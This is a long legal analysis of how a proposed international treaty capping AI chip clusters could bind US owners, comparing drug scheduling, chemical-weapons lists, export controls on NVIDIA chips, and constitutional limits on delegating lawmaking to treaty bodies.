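The dispute would carry over to chips almost unchanged. Suppose the treaty body cuts the threshold to 8 H100-equivalents and the statute tells a regulator to issue the controls "most appropriate to carry out" the treaty. On the 1977 court's approach, the regulator could go straight to 8, but would need the ordinary procedure, with evidence and public comment, to go down to 4. On the Acting Attorney General's approach, the regulator could choose 4 immediately, since a threshold of 4 also satisfies a treaty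 that requires 8. (Whether Congress may hand over that much choice is partly a constitutional question, and Pennington and Zorn (2023), in *The Controlled Substances Act*, argue that section 811(d)(1) already delegates too much to an international body.)

### Ten months or five years

The Commission voted on 12 March 2025 to list two nitazenes, synthetic opioids with effects similar to fentanyl's. The UN's letter reached Washington on 9 June. DEA published its final order, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), on 12 January 2026, ten months after the vote, and the order took effect on 11 February. DEA did not invite public comment, saying that the Act exempts such orders.

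Possessing any quantity of either nitazene without authorization was already illegal by then, because DEA had temporarily placed both in schedule I on 15 August 2025, using a separate power to deal with imminent hazards to public safety. The January order made that status permanent. A treaty listing can thus lead to criminal liability for possession alone, but only after an American official has published an order.

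Delays under the 1971 Convention have been much longer. The Commission voted in April 2021 to list 3-MeO-PCP, a hallucinogen related to PCP, and the UN notified the United States on 10 June. A listing under that Convention normally takes full effect 180 days after notification, which would have been in early December 2021. DEA asked the health department for an evaluation in October 2021 and received it in November 2022, but didn't propose a rule until June 2025. DEA's final rule, also titled *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), took effect on 22 April 2026, five years after the vote.

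Congress had provided for a temporary order in this situation, but DEA acknowledged in the rule that the procedures for it "were not followed". DEA (2026) said the same in May about a synthetic cannabinoid that the Commission had also listed in April 2021, and DEA (2026) said it in January about 4-fluoroamphetamine, a stimulant that the Commission had listed in March 2018.

These few cases can't show that the simpler procedure caused the faster result. Nitazenes are killing people, so DEA had a reason to hurry that it may not have had for an obscure hallucinogen. But section 811(d)(1) requires only one official to sign one order, whereas the 1971 procedure requires two departments to consult each other first. The cases are consistent with the idea that each extra participant can delay a listing.

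The word "shall" did little to prevent the delays. A court can order an agency to do what a statute requires, but only if somebody with a sufficient stake sues, and few people are harmed when a drug is left off a schedule. The same would be true of chips. A university with 12 H100s would be unlikely to sue the government for failing to regulate it, and China couldn't easily bring such a case in an American court. If the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks threefold every year, a five-year delay would leave the American threshold 243 times too high.

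### Commerce's chip thresholds

The Commerce Department can decide for itself which AI chips to control for export, because no treaty sets the list. It has revised its definitions much faster than the DEA carries out some UN drug listings. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes quick revisions easier by exempting export rules from the usual requirements for public comment and from most judicial review.

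Commerce's first rule on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it had a processing score of at least 4,800, on a scale equivalent to TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. NVIDIA's A100 met both thresholds. The company responded within weeks with the A800, which had the same processing speed but a transfer rate of 400 GB/s. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

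In October 2023 Commerce dropped the transfer test, which brought both chips under control. It also added *performance density*:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2}$$

The measure was meant to stop buyers from getting around a per-chip limit by combining many small, efficient chips. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density was at least 5.92. A second tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

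NVIDIA then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just under 3.2. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but reads its memory faster, at 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. That makes it useful for running trained models, because memory speed often limits that work more than arithmetic does.

Commerce closed this gap in April 2025 without publishing a new rule. It told NVIDIA by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The public learned the details from NVIDIA's filing to investors. By July the government had said it would approve H20 sales after all.

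A rule from January 2026 instead uses memory bandwidth to identify chips that Commerce may approve for export. Exporters still need a licence to sell advanced chips to China, but if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, Commerce now considers applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Other conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales volume.

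| Date | Measures | Chips just outside the controls, or inside the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Processing score and transfer rate between chips | A800 and H800, with a reduced transfer rate |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9 |
| April 2025 | Memory and interconnect bandwidth, by letter | None that was comparable to the H20 |
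| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth, for lenient review | NVIDIA's H200 (about 15,840 and 4,800 GB/s) and AMD's MI325X (about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s) |

NVIDIA adjusted its chips to meet the thresholds in 2022 and 2023, but in 2026 Commerce seems to have set the thresholds based on chips that were already on sale.

This history supports letting a regulator change which chip properties the list uses, as well as the thresholds. Lowering the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 4,000 would not have been a sensible response to the H20, whose advantage was in its memory. A treaty that used only TPP would have the same weakness. Each H20 has 2,368 TPP, so an owner could keep 107 of them in an unmonitored room under MIRI's threshold of 253,440 TPP. Each also has 96 GB of memory, so MIRI's proposed limit of 1,280 GB would allow only 13.

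The same freedom makes the controls less dependable. In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule that would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A treaty partner relying on American controls would have had no say in that decision, or in the reversal on the H20.

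### Export law and chips that stay at home

The 2018 Act almost certainly doesn't allow Commerce to apply a treaty threshold to American owners, even though Commerce already has the metrics and the engineers. The Act covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which it defines as changes in an item's use or user within the same *foreign* country.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. But that rule concerns know-how, such as the design of a chip, and a foreign student who runs a program on the laboratory's H100s doesn't learn how to make one. The Act also lets the government restrict some activities of Americans wherever they are, such as helping with foreign nuclear weapons, missiles or military intelligence, but keeping 12 chips for university research isn't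 one of those activities.

Export law therefore gives the Commerce Department more power over American chips abroad than over the same chips at home. Commerce could make a licence for a buyer in Singapore conditional on keeping the chips in a declared facility, and could control their resale. It has no comparable power over a laboratory in Ohio that bought its chips from an American supplier. Commerce might try to argue that monitoring domestic clusters prevents smuggling, but courts now interpret agencies' powers for themselves, and requiring owners to move computers they lawfully own has little to do with controlling exports.

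The federal government has come closer to regulating domestic clusters under a different law, the Defense Production Act, which lets it collect information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden ordered Commerce to use the act to make companies report large computing clusters. The order told Commerce to define these clusters and update the definition regularly. Until Commerce did so, the threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 101,000 H100-equivalents. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final.

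That threshold was more than 6,000 times MIRI's, and the companies only had to file reports. A power to collect information might support a register of smaller clusters, but it wouldn't let an official order the laboratory to ship its chips to another site. Congress would have to pass an implementing statute to authorize such orders and say which official may revise the threshold.

### The laboratory and the regulator

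Suppose the cut from 16 to 8 binds the United States on 1 March, and the statute gives the regulator 60 days to copy it and owners another 30 days to comply. If the regulator uses all the time allowed, the laboratory can keep its 12 H100s together until 30 May. The new rule appears in the Federal Register, and the laboratory then has 30 days to move four chips to another building. It could sue if the regulator mistakenly wrote 6 instead of 8, but it would gain little by arguing that 8 is too low for a university, because the regulator had no power to choose a different number. If the regulator misses the deadline, the laboratory can still keep all 12 chips together.

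When the regulator can choose how to meet the treaty's requirements, a university laboratory can challenge more of its decision. MIRI's draft requires covered clusters to be in declared facilities that monitors can watch. A regulator might meet this requirement by declaring the laboratory's own room and installing monitoring equipment there. Another might find it cheaper to make every small owner ship its chips to a central site. The university could submit evidence about its research and ask a court to overturn an unreasonable choice. It couldn't get an exemption from monitoring altogether, just as NORML couldn't get controls on cannabis reduced below the treaty's minimum.

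If the regulator can choose whether to adopt the treaty change, the laboratory might never have to do anything. A regulator who thought the cut would harm university research could leave the American threshold at 16, which would put the United States in breach of the treaty. That outcome would be odd under MIRI's draft, because the American member of the Executive Council could have vetoed the cut. It is more likely if the member and the regulator answer to different departments, or if a new President takes office between the two decisions.

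Under any of the three forms, a thirty-day emergency cut could expire before the regulator acted. Even to address an imminent hazard, the DEA must publish a notice and wait thirty days before issuing a temporary order.

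## Can a treaty body's decision become US law by itself?

When a regulator copies a treaty change into American rules, a federal official makes the law under power granted by Congress. With a dynamic reference, the treaty body's vote changes Americans' legal duties without any action by a federal official. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows this. The closest lower-court ruling is about a pesticide used on strawberry and tomato fields.

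### The methyl bromide case

Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were "critical". In February 2003 the United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 metric tons for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked that November and held a special meeting in March 2004, where they approved 8,942 tons. They allowed 7,659 tons of new production and expected users to take the other 1,283 tons from existing stocks. In their decisions, the parties also told governments to permit new production only where stocks fell short.

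The EPA's December 2004 rule allowed both amounts in full. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. Evidence suggested that American companies already held at least as much methyl bromide as the entire 2005 exemption. The group argued that the EPA should have reduced new production to account for those stocks, reserved the stocks for critical users, and reconsidered how much farmers needed. The EPA answered that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the rest of the text was "hortatory", meaning that it urged governments to act but didn't require them to.

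The group argued that the parties' decisions limited the EPA, because the Clean Air Act lets the agency grant these exemptions only as far as the Protocol allows, and the Protocol leaves the exemptions to the parties. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in August 2006. Judge Randolph wrote that the decisions were "not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. In the court's view, the Protocol contained only an "agreement to agree", and because the parties' later decisions filled gaps in the treaty, they were political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiation.

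In Randolph's example, the Senate approves a treaty with Germany and France to conserve fuel, and the three governments later agree at a meeting to lower highway speed limits to 45 miles per hour. Nobody would think that American drivers had to slow down.

Randolph also warned that if the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or authorized changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. Either, he wrote, would raise "serious constitutional questions". Lawyers have quoted the warning ever since, but the court read the statute in a way that avoided those questions, so the case did not decide that Congress lacks the power to adopt a treaty body's decisions.

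In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards agreed with the result but called the holding "precise and limited." Edwards supported it because nothing in the Protocol suggested that the decisions would bind domestic courts, and because the decisions didn't clarify any ambiguous treaty term. Edwards expressly left open whether American courts must follow an international tribunal's judgment when the United States has promised to accept it.

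The ruling is harder to apply than it looks because the March 2004 decision did have an effect in American law, even though nobody could enforce its conditions. The Protocol banned methyl bromide unless the parties decided to permit it, so the EPA could not have granted an exemption without that decision. The opinion doesn't explain whether the EPA could have gone further and allowed 8,000 tons of new production.

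### Why a chip threshold might come out differently

Both sides in the methyl bromide case agreed that the decisions were not "adjustments", which the Clean Air Act's definition of the Protocol expressly includes. The judges therefore never had to consider what happens when the treaty's parties change a number in the treaty itself and Congress has provided in advance that the law will include such changes.

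Lowering MIRI's threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 would be that kind of change, because it would replace a figure in Article II of the draft. If Congress had defined "covered chip cluster" to include changes made by the treaty body, a court couldn't easily read the statute to exclude them, and it would have to decide the constitutional question that the D.C. Circuit avoided.

The parties' positions would also be reversed. In 2006 a private environmental group wanted to enforce the treaty decisions and the government resisted, whereas here the government would be trying to enforce a duty against the university laboratory with 12 H100s. The laboratory could get its case heard by pointing to the order to move its computers, while the environmental group had to rely on a statistical estimate that two to four of its nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer.

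### Medellín and the need for clear words

The Supreme Court took up a related question two years later. A treaty required Texas to tell José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, that he could contact his consulate, but the state sentenced him to death for murder without doing so. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then directed state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

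In *Medellín v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) was not by itself binding federal law. The United States had promised other countries to comply with the ICJ, but the treaties didn't turn its judgments into rules for American courts. The justices found support in foreign practice, because nobody could name a country that treated ICJ judgments as binding in its domestic courts, even among the 47 that had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over the same kind of dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment* explains that neither the judgment nor the President's order to comply with it could displace Texas's procedural rules.

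Under *Medellín*, if the United States ratified an agreement like MIRI's and Congress passed no implementing statute, a lower chip threshold would almost certainly not bind the laboratory. The President couldn't make it binding just by ordering the university to obey. The result would be different if the treaty clearly gave the treaty body's decisions direct effect, but Article V of the draft doesn't seem to do that, because it requires governments to ensure a result.

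*Medellín* offers less guidance once Congress has passed a statute. McGinnis (2009) writes in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation* that all the justices seemed to assume American lawmakers could give the ICJ's judgments domestic force. McGinnis reads the decision as setting a *clear-statement rule*, under which lawmakers must say so plainly if they want an international body's decisions to bind people at home. Curtis Bradley and Julian Ku, also law professors, had already proposed such rules. Bradley suggested that courts should presume that international bodies' decisions create no enforceable law until Congress implements them. Ku wanted a "super-strong" version that only unmistakable wording would satisfy.

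A clear-statement rule makes members of Congress face what they are giving away, and it gives opponents something to campaign against before the vote. But if Congress wrote the words plainly, the rule wouldn't protect the laboratory, which would have to argue that the Constitution forbids the arrangement even so.

### Lawmaking by outsiders

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Courts let Congress delegate some of this power to federal agencies if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and the Supreme Court applied that test leniently as recently as 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Critics of international delegation argue that this leniency depends on who receives the power. Congress can question an agency's head and cut its budget, and the President can usually dismiss the head, whereas the director of a treaty's technical body answers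 to many governments at once.

Zaring's *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law* quotes Ku's version of this point, that international organizations are "largely independent of other mechanisms of federal control". The critics also rely on cases about private groups. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. Pennington and Zorn describe current doctrine as allowing private groups to help an agency only if the agency can accept, reject or modify what they propose. With a pure dynamic reference, no American official has that power over a treaty change.

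The comparison between a treaty body and a private company is imperfect, because a treaty body has no competitors to harm and its members are governments, which have public responsibilities, though not to Americans. But some of those governments may be rivals of the United States. China, for example, would have an obvious interest in a rule that forced American laboratories to shut down hardware, especially if its own laboratories could hide theirs more easily.

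A related objection is that a treaty council's decision doesn't go through the procedure for making federal law. A federal law must pass the House and the Senate in the same form, and the President must sign it unless two thirds of both houses override a veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one house of Congress cancel an immigration official's decision, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law. Critics argue that if the House can't change those rights alone, a council with no members of Congress can't either.

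*Chadha* limits Congress's own attempts to change legal rights without passing a statute. Agencies regularly change people's legal rights without a vote in either house, and the Court accepts this because they are carrying out a statute that both houses passed. The objection that neither house voted on a treaty body's decision therefore works only if a treaty body can't carry out a statute the way an agency can.

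### Amending a treaty without the Senate

The Senate has a separate objection, because presidents have generally asked for its consent to amendments as well as to new treaties. If a treaty body can change the treaty's central number without that consent, the terms in force may no longer be the ones the Senate approved.

Senators had this argument over New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026. The treaty created a Bilateral Consultative Commission, in which the two governments could change the treaty's protocol of technical rules without the amendment procedure, as long as the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Mitt Romney, then preparing to run for president, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the commission had broad latitude to amend the treaty, including on missile defence. The Obama administration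 replied that the commission could make only technical changes and that any substantive change would go back to the Senate.

The Senate consented in December 2010 but required the President to consult the leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before the commission met to consider certain kinds of proposals. The consultation was to address whether the proposed change would amount to an amendment requiring the Senate's consent. The senators thus accepted that a joint commission could make some changes without their consent.

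That compromise would be hard to copy for chips. Nobody suggested that New START's commission could change the treaty's numerical limits, such as 1,550 deployed warheads, but under MIRI's draft, changing the equivalent number would be part of the treaty body's main job. New START also regulated missiles that belonged to two governments. Wrongly treating a change as technical would have annoyed senators, whereas the same mistake with chips could make a university's computer room illegal.

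Defenders can reply that a treaty body does not amend a treaty by using a power the treaty already gives it. The Senate read that power before voting and consented to it, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for changing the schedules. This reply is good when the power is narrow, but weaker for Article XIV of MIRI's draft, which lets the Executive Council amend the articles themselves by consensus. If the Senate consented to that, it would be consenting to almost any later treaty on the subject.

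This objection applies only to treaties that need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If the President instead made the agreement with the approval of simple majorities in both houses, as presidents often do for trade, there would be no two-thirds vote to protect.

### Officials nobody in Washington appointed

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the President to appoint "Officers of the United States", usually with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the President, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers without the Senate's consent. An officer is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under US law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (updated May 2026).

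Yoo (1998), in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution*, applied an earlier form of this test to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention's inspectors would choose which American plants to visit, from perhaps 10,000 eligible sites, and would question staff and take samples there. Under the bill then before Congress, an owner who obstructed them would break federal law. Yoo argued that the inspectors would therefore be exercising federal power, much as an American investigator does. But the President had not appointed them and couldn't remove them, so voters would have nobody to hold accountable if the inspectors abused their position.

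The Justice Department answered that the clause covers only people who already work for the federal government. Yoo thought this would make the clause useless, because Congress could avoid it by giving the Federal Election Commission's powers to Common Cause, a campaign group, or by letting the American Bar Association run courts-martial. McGinnis reports that defenders of international panels have since argued instead that international officials hold office under international law, so they aren't officers of the United States.

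Neither side has a complete answer. The defenders are right that nobody would normally call the Convention's Director-General an American officer. But an American statute gave the inspectors their power to enter a plant in Ohio, and a treaty body whose vote changes a criminal threshold there would also get its domestic power from an American statute. It is therefore hard to argue that only international law applies.

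Yoo also suggested making inspections depend on the owner's consent or barring prosecutors from using what the inspectors found. The implementing statute that Congress passed later in 1998 partly adopted this approach by requiring a warrant from an American judge if the owner refuses entry. For a list of covered hardware, the equivalent remedy is to require an American official to adopt the treaty body's changes before they bind owners, which turns the dynamic reference into updating by regulation.

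### The case for letting Congress point abroad

Defenders point out that Congress passed, and the President signed, a statute containing the words "as amended from time to time". On this view, the treaty body makes no American law, because Congress has already specified what follows from its decisions. Similarly, a statute can tie pensions to the price of food, although farmers and shoppers set that price without thinking of pensioners.

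The Supreme Court has let Congress adopt future state laws in advance, which goes much further than adopting a price index. Under federal law, an act on a federal base is a federal crime if it would be a crime under the surrounding state's law and no federal law covers it. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Court allowed federal prosecutors to try a man for acts at an air force base in Texas under a Texas law passed after the federal statute. The Court treated the Texas law as Congress's own choice, because Congress had decided to keep adopting state law and could stop whenever it liked. Justice Douglas dissented, objecting that Congress had let the states write federal criminal law.

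*Sharpnack* is probably the best precedent for a dynamic chip definition, because it involved a crime punishable by prison and a rule that an outside lawmaker adopted after Congress passed the statute. But that lawmaker was the Texas legislature, which is part of the American constitutional system and was making rules for everyone in Texas. Texans who disliked the law could vote against the legislators who wrote it. A treaty body's threshold would also apply broadly, in many countries at once, which offers some protection against unfair treatment, but Americans would have no vote over most of the people who set it.

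The Jay Treaty of 1794 also offers some historical support. It created a five-member commission to decide which debts British creditors could recover. McGinnis points out that the Senate had approved only the American commissioners, who were a minority, and that the treaty made the commission's awards conclusive. A congressman from Virginia complained that this created a supreme court of appeals unknown to American law. Alexander Hamilton defended the treaty, arguing that the treaty power was broad enough to create such tribunals. McGinnis treats this episode as strong evidence of what the Constitution originally allowed. However, the treaty made the US government pay the awards, and the commission had no power to order private citizens to give up property.

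A more modern example is the system of two-country panels that review certain import duties, which began under the late-1980s trade agreement between the United States and Canada and continued under its successors. The panels' rulings bind American agencies in individual cases. But the panels apply American trade law to a past dispute, which is a much smaller power than changing the rule for everybody.

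Congress could repeal the reference, but that would also be difficult. Hathaway (2009), in *Presidential Power over International Law*, found that when statutes authorize presidents to make agreements, Congress almost never manages to take the power back. One reason is that the President can veto the repeal. Under a chip statute, if the President supported a threshold of 8, members of Congress who wanted to return to 16 would need two thirds of each house to override a veto, although a bare majority had been enough to create the dynamic reference. Even if they succeeded, the treaty's threshold would still be 8, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

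### Should courts treat foreign delegates more strictly?

Scholars disagree about whether a grant of power to an international body is legally the same as a grant to a domestic agency. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that it is. The Supreme Court last struck down a statute in 1935 for giving an agency too vague a power, and has since accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest". Many grants to international bodies are much narrower, so courts that applied the same rule to them would uphold most of these grants.

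The note criticizes the methyl bromide decision because Congress had told the EPA to act consistently with the Protocol, and the Protocol plainly let the parties set the exemptions. It also argues that governments couldn't agree in advance on how to phase out the pesticide, and might have reached no agreement if they hadn't left that question for later. If American courts refuse to recognize such arrangements, the United States may be unable to join agreements that would benefit it.

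That reasoning suits chips because nobody negotiating in 2026 can know how much computation a dangerous training run will need in 2030. An instruction to "keep the smallest monitored cluster below what a prohibited run would require" is also far more precise than "public interest". But *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* concedes that an unlimited power to amend a treaty without every party's consent might fail even the ordinary test.

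Hathaway gives a reason to doubt that delegating to a treaty body is like delegating to a domestic agency. Hathaway mainly criticizes the President's power to make agreements alone, but the comparison with agencies also applies to treaty bodies. Delegation to domestic agencies became acceptable partly because Congress added safeguards. An agency usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend its reasons in court. The statute that imposes these duties exempts foreign affairs, and no equivalent exists for international lawmaking. If Commerce set a threshold of 8 under an ordinary domestic statute, the university could submit objections and then ask a judge whether Commerce had ignored them. The Coalition Technical Body in MIRI's draft would not have to explain its decision to the university, and no American judge could order it to reconsider.

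McGinnis has similar worries but would allow international delegations with domestic effect, provided they are in treaties that two thirds of the Senate approve. The higher threshold would compensate for the loss of democratic control and give foreign governments that wanted American participation a reason to design better institutions. But a single Senate vote does little to supervise a treaty body over the next twenty years. The House would also have no vote on the treaty, though it would presumably vote on the implementing statute.

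Edward Swaine accepts that delegating to an international body differs from ordinary lawmaking but sees some value in the difference. The Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states so that neither has too much, and an international body can also check the federal government. For example, a President would find it harder to exempt a favoured company's data centre from the chip limit if the United States did not control the definition. But this check seems to offer little to a laboratory that the federal government is about to prosecute.

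*The Judicial Power and Treaty Delegation* (Van Alstine 2002) takes another middle position, defending treaties that deliberately leave gaps for the federal courts to fill. Its argument shows that a treaty can leave law unfinished without violating the Constitution, but a technical secretariat, unlike a federal court, is outside the US constitutional system.

The ordinary test seems to measure fairly well how much power Congress has given away, but to be a poor guide to whether anyone in the United States can supervise the use of that power. A narrow instruction helps only if somebody can enforce it. An American court could perhaps refuse to apply a rule clearly outside the treaty body's authority, such as one about washing machines, but it would be much less willing to decide whether a threshold of 8 H100-equivalents was too low.

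### Four ways to reach eight

The strength of these objections depends on how the threshold falls from 16 to 8. In each of the versions below, Congress has clearly provided that the treaty's current threshold applies to private owners.

If the American representative votes to cut the threshold, the government can point to an official who chose the cut. Without a statute, that vote isn't enough to make the cut law. The United States had joined the consensus on methyl bromide, and the D.C. Circuit still refused to treat the result as law. With a clear statute, the vote makes the arrangement look much more like a normal grant of power to the executive branch, and a court would probably uphold it. The laboratory's best remaining complaint would be procedural, since the representative may have traded the threshold for a concession on something else in a negotiation no university could join.

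The position is weaker if the United States could have vetoed the cut but didn't. On one reading of MIRI's draft, a change goes ahead unless a Council member objects. No US official would have to sign anything, and a President who faced angry universities could blame the technical body. McGinnis sees the same danger in *Medellín*, where President Bush ordered the states to comply with the ICJ while distancing himself from its reasoning. A court might still uphold the change because the President could have stopped it, but it would have to treat the failure to object as a decision.

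If the United States votes against the cut and loses, American law changes over the government's objection. This couldn't happen in MIRI's two-member Council, but it could under a procedure like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, where two thirds of the parties can outvote the rest. The existing American examples mostly avoid this situation, because the United States can block the change or opt out of it, or because the change reaches owners only through a regulator such as the EPA. The government would have to rely almost entirely on *Sharpnack* and argue that Congress had accepted the risk of losing votes when it wrote the statute, and a court could accept or reject that argument.

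An emergency change is the most likely to fail. Under MIRI's draft, the Director-General's thirty-day cut would take effect before any vote, and an American objection might not end it early. The United States couldn't count on having the Director-General recalled, because China could presumably block it. Congress couldn't realistically repeal the reference within a month.

American law gives officials some emergency powers over private people, and the DEA uses one to schedule dangerous drugs temporarily. But the President can remove the head of the DEA. The Director-General would hold a continuing office, would change Americans' legal duties acting alone, and would owe the job partly to the Chinese government. These facts would strongly support Yoo's argument. A judge would probably try to read the statute as excluding emergency orders, and might well refuse to enforce them if Congress had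 expressly included them.

### Does a veto make it a grant to the President?

The government's best defence of MIRI's design is the American veto. If the American member of the Council follows the President's instructions, no threshold could change against the President's wishes except in an emergency. The government could therefore describe the statute as giving the President power to change the threshold whenever China agrees.

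Congress has made such grants for more than a century. The tariff law of 1890 let the President end the duty-free import of sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries that taxed American products unfairly, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Field v. Clark* (1892). In 1934 Congress let the President cut tariffs by up to half in agreements with foreign governments. These laws made American rules depend partly on what foreign governments did, but the President issued the proclamation that changed the rate.

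In McGinnis's view, Congress may let the President act if some event occurs, such as interest rates rising above a certain level. But it may not let the President rescue companies only if the heads of certain banks first declare that a rescue is in the public interest, because that divides responsibility between the President and people outside the government. A power that the President can use only with China's agreement might seem to have the same fault.

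The Supreme Court has allowed more than this suggests. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), it upheld a law that made federal tobacco inspection compulsory at an auction market only if two thirds of the growers voting approved. The Court reasoned that Congress had written the regulation itself and attached a condition to it. China's consent could be a similar condition. It would limit what the President could do, but China could not impose duties on Americans by itself.

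This argument works for the decision to cut the threshold but not for a later attempt to reverse it, because China has a veto too. If the Council lowers the threshold to 8 and a new President wants to return to 16, the Council can't do so unless China agrees. By contrast, a later administration can usually replace an American agency's rule by repeating the procedure that made it. Under the draft, one President could accept a duty for American owners that the next President had no power to lift. The new President would have to ask Congress for a new statute, and the United States would then be in breach of the agreement unless it withdrew, which takes twelve months' notice.

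The American veto may not be permanent either. Because the Council can admit new members and amend the articles, a President could accept majority voting in a larger Council without asking the Senate. The statute, though unchanged, would then let other governments set the threshold over the President's objection. A court that had upheld the statute because of the veto would then have to reconsider.

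Describing the statute as a grant of power to the President is most convincing when the President has to act. A signed approval in the Federal Register would show who made the decision and when, and the laboratory could challenge it as an act of the American government. If the only evidence of American consent is that a representative didn't object in a closed meeting, the laboratory could fairly argue that the treaty body made the rule.

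## How other legal systems handle changing treaty lists

The 2019 Novichok additions became binding on every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day, 7 June 2020, which allows a direct comparison between countries. The United States applied the new entries to companies seven months late, while several other governments were on time.

The Novichok additions were an easy test, though. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes them as an important act of cooperation at a time when governments were otherwise accusing each other of cheating. Hardly any company wanted to make the chemicals. The dates therefore show how fast each system moves when nobody objects. Shipping rules and constitutional cases are better evidence of how objections affect the process.

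### A British list that is only a copy

Section 19 of the United Kingdom's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* forbids anyone without a licence to make, keep or use a Schedule 1 chemical, even for a legitimate purpose such as research. It defines these chemicals as the ones listed in the treaty's annex. The Act also reprints Schedule 1 at the back, much as Congress copied the schedules two years later, but the British reprint is only "for ease of reference".

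The government seems to treat this as a dynamic reference. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* requires licences for entries 1A13 to 1A16, which were added in 2019. Its list of relevant British legislation includes no order updating the reprint. If that list is complete, Britain applied the additions without making any new law.

A chemist prosecuted for keeping an unlicensed Novichok could argue that the reference is static. The Act defines the Convention as the one "signed at Paris on 13 January 1993", without the words "as amended". Section 36 also lets a minister change the Act by order to give effect to treaty amendments, a power Parliament would hardly have needed if amendments took effect automatically. The government could answer that the power is useful for keeping the reprint accurate and changing other parts of the Act. I think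 the government's argument is stronger, because a list provided for ease of reference can't easily override the list it refers to. But courts are reluctant to resolve doubts about a criminal offence against the defendant.

Section 36 is a *Henry VIII power*, the British name for a power that lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament. An order that changes only the reprinted list takes effect unless either House votes to annul it, but an order that changes anything else in the Act needs the approval of both Houses. A chip statute could similarly let an order lowering the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 take effect unless annulled, and require a vote of approval for an order adding a memory test.

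The British guidance also goes beyond the treaty's wording. It requires licences for some chemicals that share a structure with a listed one, and since 1 January 2020 it has covered the A chain of ricin, one of the toxin's two parts. A court might readily treat a slightly heavier version of a listed molecule as the listed molecule, but be less willing to treat one part of a listed toxin as the whole when the consequence is a criminal offence.

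Nobody has had much reason to press these points. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), only 11 organisations held licences for Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, and only two could produce them. Outside Scotland, a prosecution for unlicensed possession also requires a minister's consent, which gives some protection to a laboratory that made an honest mistake.

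### A regulation on the right day

Like the United States, Australia changed its domestic list by regulation, but without the delay. *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from Australia's safeguards and non-proliferation office (ASNO), reports that officials consulted industry and found no past or present interest in producing or using the chemicals. The Governor-General signed the Australian Government's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Amendment (Annex on Chemicals) Regulations 2020* (2020) on 28 May, and they took effect on 7 June, the same day as the treaty change. Parliament didn't have to vote first, but either chamber could have disallowed the regulations afterwards.

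The American delay therefore had little to do with updating by regulation. Australia had more than six months between the Conference's decision and the deadline, and used that time to amend its regulations.

Canada involved its Parliament earlier. According to the trade publication WorldECR (2020), the foreign minister announced on 10 March 2020 that Canada was tabling the additions, or presenting them to Parliament. Under Canadian policy, tabling normally gives members 21 sitting days to debate a treaty action, but the government doesn't need to win a vote.

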